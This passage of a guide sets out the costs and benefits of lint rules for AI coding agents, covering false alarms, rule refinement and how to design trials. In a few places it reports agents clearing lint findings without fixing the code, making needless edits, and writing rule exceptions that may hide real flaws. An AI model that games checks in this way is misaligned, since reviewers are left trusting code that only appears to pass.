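Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a month, 2% of them break the rule, and the check catches 90% of those. If each of these 18 catches saves $50, the rule saves $900 a month. Ten false alarms at $5 each cost $50, and upkeep costs another $50. The net saving is $800 a month, before the cost of writing the rule. All these numbers are assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

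| Assumption that changes | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| None | $800 gain |
| Each false alarm costs $25 | $600 gain |
| Agents make 100 changes a month, with one false alarm | $35 gain |
| 0.05% of changes break the rule | $77.50 loss |
| There are 54 false alarms at $25 each | $500 loss |

At a rate of 0.05%, the check catches about 0.45 errors a month. The rule costs $100 a month, so it loses money unless each error it catches would have cost more than about $222. A stray print statement rarely costs that much, but an unsafe query might. If the query has a 1% chance of causing a leak that costs $100,000, its expected cost is $1,000.

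A team can easily overestimate how much each catch saves. If a reviewer would have noticed the print statement anyway, the rule saves only the reviewer's time and one more round of changes. The team should count a catch only if the agent repairs the code properly, since deleting the message saves nothing.

Writing a rule is a one-off cost. If it takes a programmer 12 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, the cost is $1,200. The rule that gains $800 a month pays for itself in six weeks, while one that gains $35 a month would take almost three years. If a model writes the check for less than a dollar and a programmer spends two hours reviewing it, the cost falls to about $200. Cheaper checks make more rules worthwhile, but each new rule adds upkeep and false alarms.

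### What false alarms did to human teams

Studies from before coding agents show that false alarms led people to abandon analysers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three attempts by Google, between 2006 and 2011, to get its developers to use FindBugs, a tool that searches Java programs for likely bugs. The first attempt put the results of a nightly run on a web page, which few engineers visited because it wasn't part of their normal work.

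Next, a small team sorted the findings by hand and filed bug reports. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed reports for 44% of these but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. Finally, the team posted findings as comments on proposed changes. Developers lost confidence because of the false alarms, and Google dropped the system when it replaced its review tool in 2011.

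Google later adopted strict limits on false alarms. A check that stopped compilation could raise none, and had to concern correctness rather than style. For checks that commented during code review, the limit was 10% of findings. Reviewers could click "Not useful" on a finding, and if they did so for more than 10% of an analyser's findings, Google switched it off until its developers had improved it.

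Google counted a finding as a false alarm if developers took no useful action on it, even if it was correct. One check reported calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the check had miscounted. It was right each time, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used others. The complaints stopped after the team added to the message that the function accepted only `%s`.

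*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes similar experience with Coverity, a commercial analyser. According to a reader's summary in the online discussion *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), Coverity's makers considered a false-alarm rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. If the first few reports were wrong, people rejected the whole tool.

False alarms also pile up. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, points out that developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms in the code. Suppose a tool reports 80 real defects and 20 false alarms, and the team fixes all 80 defects. If it reports 8 more real defects and 2 more false alarms the next month, 22 of the 30 findings on the list are false, although the tool is as accurate as before.

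By these standards, the rule in the break-even calculation is poor. Ten of its 28 monthly findings, or 36%, are false alarms, so Google would have switched it off despite the $800 gain. The calculation leaves out the damage false alarms do to people's trust in every other rule.

### Narrowing a rule instead of silencing it

A suppression comment removes one false alarm, but the next change may cause another like it. A team can instead change the rule so that it no longer matches that kind of code. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, tried this with the security analyser CodeQL. They took the ten checks that raised the most false alarms in 110 Java projects and examined 500 of those false alarms by hand.

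In 36.6% of cases, the program already made the value safe in a way that CodeQL missed. In 29.4%, an attacker could not reach the code, such as when it was in a test or an internal tool. In 27.6%, CodeQL had no information about whom the project trusts. For example, it flagged a file operation that only administrators could start.

The researchers wrote exceptions for these patterns, and the exceptions removed 81.8% of the 500 false alarms. They removed only 15.8% of all the findings from the ten checks, because many of them depended on the names of functions in one project. The exceptions also hid 7 of the 56 findings that pointed to real vulnerabilities. An exception for test and example code hid some of those 7, so even an exception that looks safe can hide a real flaw.

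Sajadi and colleagues then gave Codex and Claude Code 50 other false alarms and asked them to adapt the rule to the project. Each agent succeeded in 14 cases when it started from scratch. When given one of the researchers' exceptions as a template, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31. Success meant only that the rule compiled and the false alarm disappeared, so some of the new exceptions may have hidden real flaws.

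In the refund service, the team should exempt only the start-up function that has to print, not the whole folder. A folder-wide exception would also allow printing in any code that an agent later adds there.

### Do agents change the balance?

Language models can make it much cheaper to sort false alarms from real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 findings from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false alarms. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each finding, so all 433 would take about 108 hours at 15 minutes each. Depending on the method, a model classified a finding in 2 to 110 seconds for between $0.0011 and $0.12, so even the most expensive method would cost about $52 for all 433.

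The best methods, which combined a model with further program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. Du and colleagues found that models had more trouble with long code and with conditions that depend on each other. The study covered only three types of bug. A team that filters findings this way will still lose a few real bugs.

An agent also doesn't tire of false alarms as Google's engineers did, since it normally starts each session with no memory of the last. But where a person might ignore a false alarm and leave the code alone, an agent may obey it, as Lunghi's models did when they removed a server address that the task required. If one of the ten false alarms in the break-even calculation leads an agent to break something that costs $500 to repair, the gain falls from $800 to $300.

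With agents, false alarms therefore take less effort to read but may do more harm when acted on. Google's strict limit still seems sensible for a rule that blocks a change. A looser limit is reasonable for findings that a second model sorts before the coding agent receives them, provided somebody regularly checks a sample of what the second model discards.

### A trial with and without the rule

The silent month shows how often agents break the rule, but not whether enforcing it leads to better code. To measure that, the team can have agents do the same tasks with and without the rule. The tasks could come from the repository's history, with the code restored to its state before each one. The hook would run the linter in both arms of the trial, but with the console rule in only one.

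Everything else should stay the same, including the model version and the rules file. If AGENTS.md bans console output in both arms, the trial measures what the linter adds to that instruction, but if only one arm has the instruction, the team can't separate the two effects. The team should also decide in advance what counts as a success, so that it can't choose the most flattering measure afterwards. Hidden tests are a better measure than lint findings, because an agent can clear the findings without improving the code.

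In some tasks, the team should give the agent a correct change to review, as in five of Wynter's pull requests. Any edits the agent makes to the code are then unnecessary, and a rule that causes them does harm that the team might not see in the other tasks.

For the remaining tasks, the team can count needless edits by undoing one block at a time, as Goel and colleagues did. Patch size is a poor substitute. In their study of SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Undoing blocks overstates waste when the tests are incomplete. With only the benchmark's tests, the method marked 33% of the developers' own code blocks as unneeded, and extra tests of behaviour reduced this to 3%. The difference between the two arms is therefore more informative than either count.

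The trial should also record the cost per accepted change, which is the cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of changes that pass the hidden tests and review. Suppose 100 runs without the rule cost $1.00 each and produce 80 accepted changes, or $1.25 per change. With the rule, 100 runs cost $1.10 each but produce 90 accepted changes, so the cost per change falls to $1.22. Similarly, in LINTBENCH, documentation made the prompts longer but reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost per working check from $0.15 to $0.12.

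### How many runs a trial needs

Chance can easily mislead a small trial. If agents break a rule in 10% of runs, ten runs without a violation are unremarkable, since this happens about a third of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that break the rule without and with enforcement. Using 1.96 limits the chance of detecting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For a fall from 10% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135 runs per arm. The team would expect 13 or 14 violations without enforcement and about three with it.

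| Violations without the rule | Violations with the rule | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about 135 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 0.2% | about 520 |
| 0.05% | 0.005% | about 21,300 |

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Five runs of one task provide less information than one run each of five tasks, because an agent that makes an error on a task will probably make the same error again. The team should use as many different tasks as it can and compare the two arms task by task.

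In Gloaguen's experiment, Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.15 a run without a rules file. At that rate, 270 runs would cost about $310, which is affordable for a rule that might save $800 a month. A trial of a rule that agents break in 0.05% of changes would cost about $49,000. The team can instead plant violations in the tasks, as Wynter did. This shows whether agents repair violations properly, but not how often they introduce them.

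### When to retire a rule

A rule can become unnecessary if the team replaces its logging package or switches to a model that no longer prints to the console. A stronger constraint can also make a rule redundant. Once every query goes through `safedb`, a lint rule against pasting names into query text adds little. Google tracks how well its analysis tools perform, and a small team can do the same by counting each rule's findings every month.

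Suppose the console rule produces no findings in six months, during which agents make 6,000 changes. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without an event, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 0.05%. There have been no false alarms either, so the rule's only cost is $50 a month in upkeep. Even at that rate, the rule would pay for itself only if each error cost more than about $111, so the team can probably retire it.

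Before deleting the rule, the team should run the check on a file that contains a print statement, in case a linter update has broken the check. The team can instead switch the rule back to silent mode and keep recording violations, in case a new model starts printing to the console again.
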